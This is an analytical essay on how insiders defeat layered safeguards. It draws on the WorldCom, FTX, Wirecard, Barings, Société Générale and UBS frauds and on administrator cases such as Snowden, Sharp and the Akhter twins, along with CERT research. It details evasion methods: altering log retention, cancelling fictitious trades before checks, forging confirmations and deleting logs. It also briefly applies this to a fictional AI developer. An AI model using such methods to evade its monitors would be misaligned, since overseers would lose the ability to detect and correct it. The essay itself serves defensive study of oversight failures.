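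The accounting staff depended on Sullivan for their jobs. According to Light Reading's *Reports*, some people who knew what was happening looked for other work, but none effectively stood up to Sullivan or to the chief executive, Bernard Ebbers. WorldCom was one of the best-paying employers in Mississippi, and executives, especially Sullivan, gave key employees money as gifts or loans. Staff comply with such orders for other reasons too, but here fear and gratitude were enough to keep them from acting as the first layer of defense.

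Arthur Andersen, the outside auditor, did no better. According to a case study from Auburn University, its auditors met the audit committee on 6 February 2002 to discuss the accounts for 2001. They told the committee that WorldCom had effective processes for line costs and for capitalizing assets, the processes that the fraud relied on. When the committee asked, they also said that they had no disagreements with management.

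The audit committee depended on what other people told it. Richard Thornburgh, the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner, concluded that its members had "barely scratched beneath the surface" of the accounting issues they reviewed, eWeek reported. The manipulation they missed ran from 1999 to the first quarter of 2002. In Senate testimony, Thornburgh (2003) described a broad breakdown of internal controls, corporate governance and individual responsibility.

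Internal audit was the safeguard that finally worked, even though its head, Cynthia Cooper, reported to Sullivan on most matters. In the spring of 2002, her team began examining capital spending and found large entries that moved line costs into asset accounts without proper support. Sullivan asked her to postpone the work, but she continued and took the findings to the chairman of the audit committee. On 25 June, WorldCom announced that it had misstated more than $3.8 billion of expenses and dismissed Sullivan. The company filed for bankruptcy the following month, and investigators later found billions more in misstatements.

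Cooper's team succeeded because it could examine the accounting entries directly and report the fraud to someone who could dismiss the finance chief. The audit committee had been poor at detecting fraud for three years, but it was essential as a place to report it. Internal audit was not a fully independent layer, though, because Sullivan had authority over it. The outcome depended on Cooper's willingness to defy him, and a different head of internal audit might well have agreed to wait.

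### FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried and Gary Wang founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019. Customers could borrow to make larger trades, so the exchange needed protection against losses they couldn't repay. Its software monitored each account and automatically closed a customer's positions when the collateral behind them fell too low. Bankman-Fried promoted this system as a reason to trust FTX.

Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the FTX exchange, was also the majority owner of Alameda Research, a trading firm that did business on it. Gary Wang, who ran FTX's technology, testified at Bankman-Fried's criminal trial in October 2023 that the software gave Alameda special privileges: its balance could fall below zero, it was exempt from the automatic closing of positions, and its credit line eventually reached $65 billion. Wang testified that Bankman-Fried had directed these arrangements.

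In terms of the five layers, this was a rule change. The risk software still protected FTX against ordinary customers. The exemption applied only to the firm owned by the exchange's chief executive, and that firm also had the easiest access to customers' money.

FTX had other possible layers of defense. FTX and Alameda were legally separate companies with different chief executives by the end, and outside accountants audited parts of the FTX group. But Bankman-Fried controlled both companies, and no strong board oversaw him. John Ray, who took over as chief executive when FTX filed for bankruptcy, told the court that many of the group's companies had never held a board meeting. He also said he had no confidence in the audited accounts and cited Alameda's secret exemption as one of the failures. An employee in Cooper's position at FTX would have had nobody like her audit committee to approach.

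Every internal safeguard at FTX failed. On 2 November 2022, the news site CoinDesk published details of Alameda's balance sheet, which showed that much of its wealth was in a token that FTX had created. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX couldn't pay them. It filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, with roughly $8 billion of customers' money missing. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy a year later.

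The customers' withdrawals exposed the shortfall because Bankman-Fried could change the balances on a screen but couldn't produce money that Alameda had already spent. This safeguard came far too late, and it worked only because a journalist had obtained a private document. The missing earlier safeguard seems to have been regular proof, given to someone outside his control, that the customers' assets existed.

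### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, had an outside check of this kind. The company claimed to earn much of its profit through partners in Asia and said that trustees held the proceeds in bank accounts. Its auditor, EY, approved its financial statements for about a decade. An auditor can ask a bank to confirm how much cash a company holds there. A finance chief may control every record inside the company but normally has no authority over what the bank tells the auditor.

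The *Financial Times* reported in June 2020 that between 2016 and 2018 EY had not obtained confirmation directly from the Singapore bank that supposedly held large sums for Wirecard. It had relied on documents and screenshots from a trustee and from Wirecard itself. Anyone who could influence the trustee's documents could therefore defeat both the trustee's confirmation and EY's audit, which looked like two layers. The PCAOB standard had warned about forged documents and about third parties who collude with managers.

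Other outside layers also failed. The *Financial Times* had been publishing doubts about Wirecard's accounts since 2015. In February 2019, after the newspaper published more serious allegations, Germany's financial regulator temporarily banned investors from betting against Wirecard's shares by short selling. The regulator then filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists. Wirecard's managers had no authority over the regulator, but the regulator had accepted the idea that the company was the victim of market manipulation.

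The allegations led Wirecard's supervisory board, which under German law is separate from the managers, to hire KPMG for a special investigation. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it couldn't verify that much of the Asian business existed. By then, €1.9 billion of Wirecard's money was supposedly in two banks in the Philippines. In June, both banks said the documents for those balances were false, and EY refused to approve the accounts for 2019. Wirecard admitted that the money probably didn't exist and filed for insolvency on 25 June. Its chief executive, Markus Braun, resigned and has denied wrongdoing. Jan Marsalek, the chief operating officer, fled the country.

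Direct confirmation from the banks was the safeguard that finally worked, and it took only a few days once the banks answered for themselves. The weakness had been in how the evidence was obtained, because an outside check is of little use to a company if its managers choose who confirms the facts or deliver the answer themselves.

### Did the Sarbanes-Oxley Act reduce fraud?

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, a month after WorldCom's announcement. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), whose project page *Consideration of Fraud in a Financial Statement Audit* describes the law as a response to a series of corporate scandals that had undermined trust in financial markets. Three of the Act's changes are directly relevant to override.

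Chief executives and finance chiefs must personally certify their company's financial reports, with criminal penalties for knowingly certifying false ones. This requirement relies on deterrence. Executives can no longer use the excuse that they didn't know what the accounts contained, but a dishonest one can still sign a false statement.

Listed companies must have an audit committee of independent directors, who appoint, pay and oversee the outside auditor. The committee must also give employees a confidential, anonymous way to raise concerns about accounting. Of the three changes, the committee requirement does the most to limit an executive's administrative reach, because managers no longer choose the auditor. Its effect depends on whether the directors are independent of the chief executive in practice.

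Managers must also assess the company's internal controls over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies the outside auditor must give an opinion on them. These reviews should make ordinary errors and thefts by junior staff less likely. They are less suited to preventing misconduct by executives, because controls can still look sound after an executive overrides them. They may still help if the auditor examines who can make exceptions.

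Evidence on whether the Act reduced fraud is thin. Beasley and colleagues drew no conclusion about it, because only 61 of the 347 companies they studied had issued fraudulent accounts for periods after 2002. The SEC often takes years to bring a case. In the few cases where auditors had given an opinion on internal controls, they had called the controls effective unless the company had already announced a correction to its accounts. These opinions gave no warning of new problems, but the sample includes only companies accused of fraud, so it leaves out any frauds that the reviews prevented.

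The same study found few meaningful differences between the audit committees of fraud companies and those of similar companies. Both groups' committees had about three members on average and met nearly four times a year. Fraud companies had more managers on their boards in the 1990s, but the difference disappeared in frauds that began between 2001 and 2004, after stock exchanges tightened their rules. It seems more likely that once every company meets the same formal requirements, meeting them no longer distinguishes the boards that challenge their executives, since the number of members and meetings doesn't measure what directors ask. The other possible explanation is that board composition may matter little.

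It is unclear how well punishment deters executives. In a COSO-sponsored study by Beasley and colleagues, at least 80% of chief executives and finance chiefs left their companies within two years of the SEC's last release on the case. Prosecutors indicted 21% of the chief executives in that time, and courts convicted about two-thirds of those. The researchers suggest that such penalties may not deter executives enough. But their sample consists of companies where deterrence had already failed, so it can't show how many executives decided against fraud because they feared prison.

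In 2014, John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan more broadly reviewed a decade of research on the Act. They found that the quality of financial reporting appeared to have improved, but that the evidence that the law caused the improvement was weak. Stock exchange rules, enforcement and investors' attitudes all changed in the same period, and the Act applied to most large listed companies at once, so researchers had few good comparisons.

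More recent figures show that fraud can occur despite the Act's safeguards. Among the American and Canadian fraud cases in the ACFE survey, 69% of the organizations required managers to certify the accounts, 66% had outside audits of their internal controls, and 59% had an independent audit committee. Without figures for organizations that had no fraud, we can't tell whether these safeguards make fraud less common. Across the whole survey, organizations with surprise audits had median losses 50% lower than those without, but the organizations with surprise audits may also have been better run in other ways.

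The survey is more informative about how frauds come to light. In the United States and Canada, tips exposed 36% of cases and external audits only 2%. Worldwide, tips exposed 43%, and more than half of the tips came from employees. This makes the Act's requirement for a confidential route to the audit committee look valuable, especially when employees would otherwise have to report an executive to that executive's own staff. The requirement would not have helped at FTX, a private company, or at Wirecard, whose shares traded in Frankfurt.

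## How did rogue traders defeat the split between trading and settlement?

WorldCom's finance chief could give orders to the accountants who posted his false entries. Traders rarely have that kind of rank, and banks have long relied on separation of duties to stop them from taking unapproved risks. The control still failed at Barings in 1995, Société Générale in 2008 and UBS in 2011. The Barings trader managed both the trading and settlement staff, but the other two traders managed neither.

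### Front office and back office

A bank's front office makes trades and enters them in the bank's systems. The back office then confirms each trade with the other party, settles it by exchanging the money and securities, and reconciles the bank's records with those of exchanges and other banks. Many banks also have a middle office, which helps traders record their trades, calculates their profits and checks that they stay within their risk limits.

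Separating trading from settlement produces two records of each trade, kept by different people. If a trader invents a trade, no other party will confirm it. If a trader hides a real one, the exchange's statement will show a position that is missing from the bank's books. French law required this separation. The *Bulletin officiel du CECEI et de la Commission bancaire* (2008), published by the country's banking authorities, cites a rule that the staff who make trades must be strictly independent of those who validate and settle them.

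The control works only if the trader can't alter the back office's record and if someone investigates when the two records disagree.

### Barings

Nick Leeson was general manager of the Singapore futures subsidiary of Barings, a London merchant bank. Barings had authorized him to profit from small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges. A trader who buys on one exchange and sells the same thing on the other takes little risk, because the two positions cancel out. Leeson instead made unauthorized bets on Japanese share and bond prices for two and a half years. He also sold options that exposed Barings to unlimited losses.

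The Bank of England's inquiry (Board of Banking Supervision, *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank*, 1995) found that Leeson effectively controlled both the front and the back office, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's summary, *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). He could make unauthorized trades and then falsify the records that should have exposed them. Shale reported in Euromoney that Leeson had even developed and installed the subsidiary's back-office system.

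Trading firms keep error accounts to hold mistaken trades until staff can correct them. Leeson used one, numbered 88888, to hide his losses. By the end of 1994 the losses exceeded £200 million, while the group's draft accounts showed a profit of £102 million.

In August 1994, Barings' internal auditors had warned of a "significant general risk" in letting Leeson both make and settle trades, The Independent reported, and they wanted him to stop supervising the accounts. But they also advised keeping him as long as possible, because profits would suffer if he left for a competitor. His managers were slow to act on the audit. They had an obvious reason not to upset him, since his supposedly low-risk trading at one point brought in more than 60% of the revenue from Barings' derivatives business worldwide.

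The delay allowed the losses to grow. The Reserve Bank of Australia notes that Barings, which had about £350 million of capital, might have survived its losses at the end of 1994. By 27 February 1995 the losses had reached £827 million, and closing the remaining positions brought the total to £927 million. About a quarter of the gross losses arose on a single day.

Head office in London funded Leeson's bets by sending cash for margin, the deposit that exchanges require from traders against possible losses. It sent Singapore a total of £760 million, more than twice the bank's capital, according to The Independent. Leeson had no authority over head office, which could have refused. But his authorized business involved very large positions and margin payments on two exchanges, so big requests for cash didn't seem strange to managers who understood the business poorly. Leeson nominally reported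 to several of them, and none took final responsibility for watching him.

Someone outside Singapore could have checked Leeson's requests against the trades. Risk.net's *Baring Securities had full details of Leeson trades, says Singapore report* describes a Singapore government finding that details of the margin calls went to another Barings company every day. The Independent's *Bank's report on Barings to slate senior managers* says the Singapore exchange had also written to ask about account 88888. Leeson hid the losses in Singapore by controlling both trading and settlement, but Barings collapsed because people outside his control didn't use the information they had.

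### Société Générale

Jérôme Kerviel was a trader at Société Générale in Paris, with five levels of managers above him and no authority over the back office. *Mission Green* (2008), a report by the bank's own inspectors, traces his fraud back to 2005. He bet on share prices and stock indexes, then entered fictitious trades that appeared to offset the bets. The inspectors found more than 1,000 of these entries. His desk had a risk limit of €125 million, but his hidden positions reached about €30 billion twice in 2007. In January 2008 he built up a position of €49 billion in less than three weeks. The bank lost €6.4 billion selling it, or €4.9 billion after subtracting his hidden profit from the year before.

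Kerviel had worked in the middle office before he became a trader, and he knew the control staff's routines. He cancelled fictitious trades before the checks that would have exposed them, and he varied his methods so that he seldom had to answer the same person twice. The inspectors later said it may be a warning sign when staff who know the controls well are promoted to trading jobs.

Kerviel also had more formal power than his job title suggests. According to the CECEI and Commission bancaire bulletin, traders on his desk had very broad rights to create, change and delete trades in the bank's software. The bank's project to stop traders from entering trades themselves wasn't due to cover this desk until 2008. In early 2007 the desk went more than two months without a manager, and Kerviel himself approved the March results for his main group of trading accounts.

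A trading assistant recorded Kerviel's trades and was supposed to make the first checks on them. The assistant reported to the operations division, which was separate from the front office, but the regulator found that in practice trading assistants lacked the necessary independence from traders. This assistant entered almost 15% of the fictitious trades. When the middle office questioned a discrepancy in July 2007, the assistant asked Kerviel for an explanation and passed it on unchanged, so the control staff received the trader's excuse from a colleague in their own division.

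The inspectors suspected collusion but couldn't question the assistant during the criminal investigation, so they left the matter to the courts. Only Kerviel later stood trial. Whether the assistant colluded with Kerviel or simply trusted him, the first check on Kerviel relied on what he said.

### How staff closed the alerts

The inspectors counted 74 alerts between June 2006 and January 2008. They defined an alert as an email exchange about Kerviel's trades that involved control staff and revealed an anomaly. They linked 39 of the alerts directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly, and found no link for the other ten.

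| Type of check | Alerts | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Market risk | 25 | Blamed recurring problems with recording trades, told Kerviel and his managers, and waited for the figures to return to normal |
| Trading results against the accounts | 13 | Accepted his explanations and corrections, even unlikely ones; managers who heard of the problem did not react |
| Front-office against back-office records | 10 | Followed procedure without verifying what he said or telling their managers |
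| Review of account balances | 7 | Checked only that internal data explained the balances |
| Details of new trades | 6 | Followed procedure without verifying what he said or telling their managers |
| Trades between group companies | 5 | Accepted that someone had named the wrong counterparty |
| Other checks | 8 | Mostly accepted a correction or explanation; one alert exposed the fraud |

Comparing the records did reveal anomalies, as intended, and the inspectors found only three cases in which staff broke their procedures. But the procedures mostly required staff to clear an anomaly, and cancelling the trade cleared it at once. The regulator also criticized the bank for having no system that would show when one trader was responsible for many anomalies. Risk.net's *Reports highlight SG weaknesses* quotes a review by PricewaterhouseCoopers that found a "mismatch" between the control staff's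 resources and the amount of trading.

Staff closed 38 alerts directly linked to Kerviel's fraud, not counting the alert that exposed it. If each had had an independent 10% chance of leading someone to verify his story with an outsider, the chance of all 38 failing would have been 0.9³⁸, or about 2%. The 10% is only an illustration, but the alerts were clearly not independent. Different teams closed them under similar procedures, often on the word of the same trader.

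The alert that exposed Kerviel came from a copy of the data that he hadn't altered. On 7 January 2008, risk staff noticed a huge exposure from eight of his trades. The employee who asked him about it later admitted not understanding his answer. Kerviel cancelled the trades two days later, the exposure disappeared from the daily report, and the risk team considered the matter closed.

By then, the finance department had received its own copy of the data to calculate how much capital the bank had to hold. The eight trades reappeared in that calculation on 15 January. Finance staff didn't understand his explanations either, but they kept asking. On 18 January he produced another forged email, one of at least seven that the inspectors found. A senior manager then proposed calling the bank supposedly on the other side of the trades, and the call showed that they were fictitious. Asking an outsider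 directly also exposed the deception at Wirecard.

The regulator reprimanded Société Générale and fined it €4 million. It held the bank responsible even though top management hadn't known about the gaps in its controls.

How much Kerviel's managers knew is still disputed. He insisted that they knew what he was doing, and they denied it. Mediapart describes a later report that found it hard to believe his direct superiors could have missed so many alerts in 2007. The bank's inspectors concluded that the managers didn't know about the fictitious trades or the size of the positions, although a former manager had tolerated smaller unauthorized bets. But the inspectors worked for the bank, which had reason to prefer a finding of carelessness to one of complicity. If Kerviel was right, his skill at avoiding checks mattered less than his managers' willingness to let him continue.

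### Had UBS learned the lesson?

Kweku Adoboli traded exchange-traded funds, which are investment funds whose shares trade like a company's, at the London branch of the Swiss bank UBS. In September 2011, UBS discovered that he had been making unauthorized trades, which cost it $2.3 billion. Like Kerviel, he had worked in a support department before becoming a trader.

The Swiss regulator, FINMA (2012), found that the UBS trader had hidden his risks with fictitious deals and late entries, among other methods. Some of the deals had deferred settlement dates, as some of Kerviel's did. Société Générale had published its inspectors' report on Kerviel more than three years earlier, so UBS could have read about the weakness in detail.

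UBS also shared a weakness with Barings. FINMA criticized it for dividing the job of monitoring Adoboli's desk unclearly between his line managers and three separate control functions. Each group may have relied on the others, much like the shirking guards Sagan described. Britain's Financial Services Authority, now the FCA, added that UBS had not done enough about risk management problems the bank had already identified.

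Channel 4 News (2012) reported that the authority's head of enforcement called Adoboli "a relatively junior trader". A jury convicted him of fraud by abuse of position but acquitted him of false accounting, and he received a seven-year sentence. UBS evidently hadn't learned enough from Société Générale, though its failure doesn't show that other banks had ignored the warning.

### Control, knowledge and influence

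Leeson had formal control of both trading and settlement, so he could change the records himself or tell the people who kept them what to do. His auditors proposed the remedy of putting someone else in charge of settlement. Société Générale already separated the two roles, but that didn't stop Kerviel.

Kerviel relied more on knowledge of how the layers worked. A person who knows what a check covers and when it happens can avoid it without changing it. Moving the check to a different department does little to prevent this. Checks at unpredictable times should help more, as should copies of records that the trader can't edit, such as the finance department's copy.

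Influence is the ability to get the people who run a safeguard to accept an explanation or overlook a problem, without having authority over them. Kerviel's assistant and many of the control staff took his word. Leeson had influence as well as control, because his apparent profits made managers in London reluctant to restrain him. A bank can limit influence by requiring staff to verify explanations with an outside party and by sending unresolved questions to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the trader's results.

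Administrative reach measures only formal control. Kerviel had little of it, yet he got past most of the checks in the table. A list of who can change each safeguard therefore gives only a minimum estimate of what an insider can defeat. At the fictional AI developer, an auditor who had previously run the logs would formally control one layer but know the gaps in two. The chief executive might have less technical knowledge but far more influence over everyone's career.

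These three cases became public because the losses grew too large to hide, so they can't show how often the split between trading and settlement fails. False trades that a back office catches within a week seldom make the news, and some successful frauds may remain secret. By the end of 2007, Kerviel had closed his hidden index positions with a secret profit of about €1.5 billion, and the bank might never have found out if he had stopped there. After the fraud came to light, Société Générale examined 315 employees whose trading or behavior showed similar warning signs and found nobody else using his methods, though a trader with different methods could have passed the same review.

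## How do system administrators get past layered security, and how often?

Kerviel needed the control staff to believe his explanations, but a system administrator may not have to explain anything, because the administrator runs the computers used for the checks.

### What a privileged account can do

An ordinary account lets its owner use a system within limits that someone else sets. A clerk, for example, can enter a payment but can't raise the limit on payments or erase the entry afterwards. The owner of a privileged account can change those limits. They can grant access, including by creating accounts that no manager knows about, and alter or delete records. They can also change settings such as how long the system keeps its logs, so that it deletes evidence automatically. Often they can act as another user, in which case the log may show the wrong person's name.

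These powers affect different layers, but one account may have all of them. A company that counts access controls, logs and audits as three layers may have only one layer against the administrator of the server that holds all three. Companies can rarely take these powers away, because somebody has to restore a database that crashes overnight. Even zero trust, a design in which systems check every request wherever it comes from, needs people to administer the checks.

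### Edward Snowden and the two-person rule

Edward Snowden worked for the US National Security Agency (NSA) in Hawaii as a contractor, first through Dell and then through Booz Allen Hamilton. In 2013 he gave journalists a large collection of classified documents. In a 2016 summary of its review, the House intelligence committee said he had removed about 1.5 million documents. His defenders dispute much of that review.

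Snowden's job as a system administrator gave him wide access to files and a reason to move them. This weakened two layers at once, because he could open many files and his copying could pass as maintenance, when the same copying by an analyst would have looked strange. The committee also said that he had obtained colleagues' credentials by misleading them, but Snowden has denied stealing passwords. He had no authority over the NSA's security staff, but Reuters reported in October 2013 that the agency had not installed its latest leak-detection software at the Hawaii site. The NSA learned from the press and its own later investigation what he had taken. The first article appeared on 5 June 2013, and Snowden identified himself four days later.

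That month the agency's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress that the NSA would introduce a two-person rule for system administrators, so that none could carry out certain sensitive actions alone. In August he announced a plan to cut the number of administrators, then about 1,000, by roughly 90%. But in 2016, the Defense Department's inspector general found that the NSA had not consistently applied two-person controls to its data centers and equipment rooms, and had not meaningfully reduced the number of privileged users.

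The two-person rule addresses the problem Snowden posed, that of an administrator working alone. But it depends on the second person paying attention, and a colleague who would share a password might also approve a request without reading it. The rule also does little to stop a director who can instruct both people.

### Terry Childs and San Francisco's network

Terry Childs, a network engineer for the city of San Francisco, built and ran much of the city's fiber network, which carried a large share of its data traffic. By 2008 he was the only person who could administer it, and he had set up the equipment so that colleagues could not easily recover control without him. He therefore controlled both access to the network and the means of restoring that access.

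Childs's managers discovered the full extent of this in July 2008, when they reassigned him and asked for the passwords. He refused to give working ones. Police arrested him, and he gave the passwords to Mayor Gavin Newsom, who visited him in jail. The city had gone 12 days without administrative control of the network, which kept running throughout.

Childs argued that he was protecting the network from people who weren't qualified to run it. A jury convicted him in 2010 of denying computer services to an authorized user, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. On appeal, he argued that the law was aimed at outside hackers, not at employees with permission to use the system. The California Court of Appeal rejected this in 2013 and held that the offense could cover an employee who used authorized access to lock out others.

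A two-person rule for sensitive changes might not have helped San Francisco, since Childs caused the crisis by refusing to act. The city needed a second administrator with working credentials, and needed to test those credentials while relations with Childs were still good.

### Nickolas Sharp at Ubiquiti

Nickolas Sharp was a senior developer at Ubiquiti, which makes wireless equipment, and had credentials for its cloud servers and code repositories. In December 2020, while interviewing for a job elsewhere, he used his administrative access to download gigabytes of confidential data. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison* (2023), he hid the downloads by changing the log retention policies and altering the names of session files so that coworkers would appear responsible.

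Ubiquiti then put Sharp on the team responding to the intrusion. While on the team, he posed as an anonymous hacker and demanded 50 bitcoin, then worth about $1.9 million, to return the data and identify a remaining weakness. He now had some power over access, logs and the investigation, which serves as an audit after an incident. The change to the retention policy is an example of a rule change.

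He had been using a service that masked his internet address, but a temporary outage at his home exposed it during the theft, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The Record's *Feds get guilty plea in Ubiquiti data extortion case* adds that the connection was logged as it came back and that the address led investigators to him. His changes to the logs evidently didn't remove that record. Without the outage, Ubiquiti might have kept looking for an outsider or suspected an innocent colleague.

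After the FBI searched his home in March 2021, Sharp told journalists that he was a whistleblower and that an unknown attacker had taken over Ubiquiti's systems. The company's share price fell by about 20% over two days, reducing its market value by more than $4 billion. He pleaded guilty in 2023 and received a six-year sentence.

A company usually wants the people who know a system best to investigate a breach of it, but they are often also the people best placed to have caused it. Ubiquiti could have reduced this risk by excluding everyone with administrative access to the stolen data from the investigation, but a small company that did this might have nobody left who understood the system.

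### The Akhter brothers

Twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter worked for Opexus, a contractor that supplied software to more than 45 US federal agencies and hosted data for some of them. On 18 February 2025, Opexus fired both brothers in an online meeting after discovering that Sohaib had a felony conviction. Both had pleaded guilty in 2015 to conspiring to break into government computers, among other offenses.

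The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) alleges that Opexus disabled Sohaib's account and network connection at about 4:50 p.m., and that he tried and failed to get in five minutes later. Muneeb's connection still worked, and between 4:56 and 5:52 he allegedly deleted about 96 databases of government information. Many held records of freedom-of-information requests, and some held sensitive investigative files. Before deleting the first database, he blocked other users from connecting to it or changing it. At 4:59 he asked an AI tool how to clear the logs.

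Other accounts give different timings. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man* (2026) says the deletions took several hours. Dissent's *Virginia Twins Arrested for Conspiring to Destroy Government Databases* (2025) quotes press coverage of a report by the security firm Mandiant, which says Muneeb deleted 34 databases during the meeting with human resources. Whichever timing is right, Opexus had locked out one brother but left the other able to destroy data, shut colleagues out and erase event logs.

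Muneeb pleaded guilty in April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*, which lists a sentencing hearing for 16 December 2026. Sims reports in *Two brothers deleted 96 federal databases after being fired* that Muneeb has since tried to withdraw the plea. A jury convicted Sohaib in May 2026 of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of a firearm.

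Opexus was almost certain to notice the loss of 96 databases, so the brothers' chances of getting away with it depended on hiding who had done it. According to the indictment, they deleted event logs, and a co-conspirator reinstalled the operating systems on both company laptops. But the indictment also quotes what the brothers said to each other during the deletions, including Sohaib's prediction of a raid. Ars Technica's *Fired hacker twins forget to end Teams recording, capture own crimes* (2026) attributes these quotations to a meeting recording that they had left running.

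As far as the public record shows, no monitoring system stopped Snowden, Childs, Sharp or the Akhters in time. Snowden identified himself, Childs's managers found out by asking for the passwords, and luck played a large part in catching Sharp and the Akhters.

### What the CERT studies found

The most detailed research on administrators comes from the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security program at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Insider Threat Study*, Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues (2005) examined 49 cases of computer sabotage at American organizations between 1996 and 2002, drawn from news databases, court databases and Secret Service files. They traced each case back from the damage to when the insider first had the idea, and used case records and interviews to answer several hundred questions about it.

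The study included only cases in which the main aim was to harm the organization or a particular person. Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84% of cases, and a specific event, most often dismissal, triggered the sabotage in 92%. The saboteurs were mostly technical staff, and 38% were system administrators. When hired, 57% had received administrator access and another 33% some other privileged access.

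By the time of the attack, many of them no longer had a right to use the system:

| Access at the time of the attack | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Still authorized | 43% |
| Employer had disabled it | 31% |
| Employer should have disabled it but had not | 26% |

Saboteurs could return through other accounts after the employer disabled their access. In a third of all cases, the insider used someone else's username and password, and in a fifth, the insider used an unauthorized account they had created. Of the 26 organizations for which the researchers had information, 65% had not changed the passwords of shared accounts when an employee left. An administrator may therefore still have access after the job ends, and the Akhter case suggests that the simplest version of this problem still occurs two decades later.

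One case in the study closely resembles the earlier calculation's example of the chief executive. An administrator at a defense manufacturer moved the company's production software onto a single server, then intimidated a coworker into giving him the only backup tapes. After the company fired him, a program he had planted deleted the software. The company put the damage at more than $10 million and laid off about 80 people. He had gained control of both layers of protection, the server and the backups, before the attack.

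In 61% of the attacks, the insider used only simple methods, such as ordinary commands that the system was designed to accept. People outside the security team, including customers and supervisors, detected 71% of the incidents, typically because data looked wrong or a system had stopped working. Such signs would be of little help against someone who quietly copies a file, because copying doesn't change the data or stop the system.

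System logs helped identify the perpetrator in 70% of cases, even though 76% of the insiders had tried to hide their identity or actions. Formal auditing helped in 13%. Keeney and colleagues recommended technical controls that enforce separation of duties and a two-person rule for administrators, so that no one could release destructive code alone. They also wanted every use of a shared account to be traceable to an individual. These are sensible inferences from how the attacks happened, but the study did not compare organizations with and without such controls.

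Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak (2008) modeled 54 sabotage cases, drawn from a collection of 150 insider crimes, as feedback loops between the insider's behavior and the employer's response. They emphasized that insiders often used access paths unknown to management. CERT's work also describes a "trust trap", in which managers monitor a trusted employee less, so they see fewer warning signs and trust the employee more. A long-serving administrator's clean record may therefore reflect either good conduct or a lack of monitoring.

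CERT found that people who stole intellectual property were more often scientists, engineers, programmers and salespeople than administrators. They generally took material they were already entitled to use, often within a month or so of resigning. CERT called one type the "ambitious leader", who recruits colleagues to get information the leader cannot reach alone. Separation of duties makes such recruitment necessary because it limits the information each employee can reach.

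### Lessons from chosen failures

Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, who had disagreed about the value of extra guards, later wrote *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014) together. It draws ten lessons from past failures, mostly in security organizations outside the nuclear industry. Each lesson is an assumption that managers should avoid, such as that background checks will solve the problem, that staff will read warning signs correctly, that insiders won't conspire, or that people follow the security rules.

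Opexus had relied on background checks that missed two federal convictions, but even a perfect check would not have flagged Snowden, who had no such convictions. Another of the guide's lessons is that insiders know the security measures and may work around them, which applies to Kerviel as much as to any administrator.

Two of the best-known insider cases involve people with unusual influence over the safeguards. Bruce Ivins, a US Army scientist, helped the FBI analyze the anthrax letters of 2001, years before the bureau concluded that he had sent them. He died before trial, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle the question. If the FBI was right, he had the same advantage as Sharp. Indira Gandhi was assassinated in 1984 by two of her bodyguards, both Sikhs, a few months after she had sent the army into the Golden Temple. Security officials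 had wanted to remove Sikh guards from her protection, but by most accounts Gandhi, the eventual victim rather than an adversary, used her authority to overrule them.

Bunn and Sagan chose their cases because they were instructive, so their guide can show that a kind of failure is possible but not how common it is. The guide is most useful as a list of excuses that readers should distrust.

### How often does it happen?

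Nobody knows how often administrators abuse their access. An estimate would require the number of abuses, including undiscovered ones, and the number of administrators who had the opportunity. The CERT studies have neither. Keeney and colleagues acknowledged that their cases might not represent those missing from media, court and Secret Service records, and that organizations may keep incidents quiet to avoid bad publicity.

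About 90% of the saboteurs had started with administrator or other privileged access, but this figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all employees had such access. If 5% of the staff at their employers had it, a privileged employee was about 171 times as likely as any other to commit sabotage. If half did, the ratio falls to nine. The higher share is conceivable because 63% of the organizations were in information and telecommunications, where many employees manage computers. Neither ratio gives the probability that a particular administrator will commit sabotage.

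The sample probably overstates how well logs work against the people most able to alter them. In it, 70% of perpetrators were identified through logs, but an insider who erased the logs and was never identified would be unlikely to appear in a court database. The sample may also exaggerate how angry and careless insiders are, since colleagues are less likely to notice a patient thief with no grievance.

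Breach statistics cover more incidents but describe them less precisely. Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* classified about 6% of 12,195 confirmed breaches as privilege misuse. That category covers misuse of any legitimate access, whether by a hospital clerk who looks up a neighbor's medical record or an administrator who copies a database, so the figure is a poor measure of how often privileged accounts are misused. The breaches come from organizations that share data with Verizon and from public reports, not from a random sample. Insider breaches can also be misclassified. Anyone recording Ubiquiti's breach in January 2021 would have blamed an outside hacker.

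Surveys sponsored by security vendors are even looser in what they count. The Ponemon Institute's reports on the cost of insider risks include malicious insiders, careless employees, and employees whose passwords outsiders have stolen. Counting all three is reasonable for a company deciding on a training budget, but a reader who uses the total to measure deliberate betrayal will greatly overestimate it. The sponsors also sell products to prevent such betrayal.

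Keeney and colleagues cite a 2004 poll of 500 security and law enforcement executives, in which only 70% could tell whether insiders or outsiders had committed the electronic crimes they experienced. Of those, 29% reported at least one known or suspected insider attack. This figure is a share of respondents, not of attacks.

### Do the findings apply to executives?

Executives barely appear in this research. In the sabotage study, only 10% of the insiders, or about five people, held professional jobs, a group that included editors, managers and auditors. Accounting research has the opposite bias, and most of the alleged frauds that Beasley and colleagues studied named a chief executive or finance chief. The difference probably reflects which cases each group of researchers set out to collect. Sabotage by command line is typically committed by administrators, since executives who want to damage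 or misuse a system have easier ways to do it.

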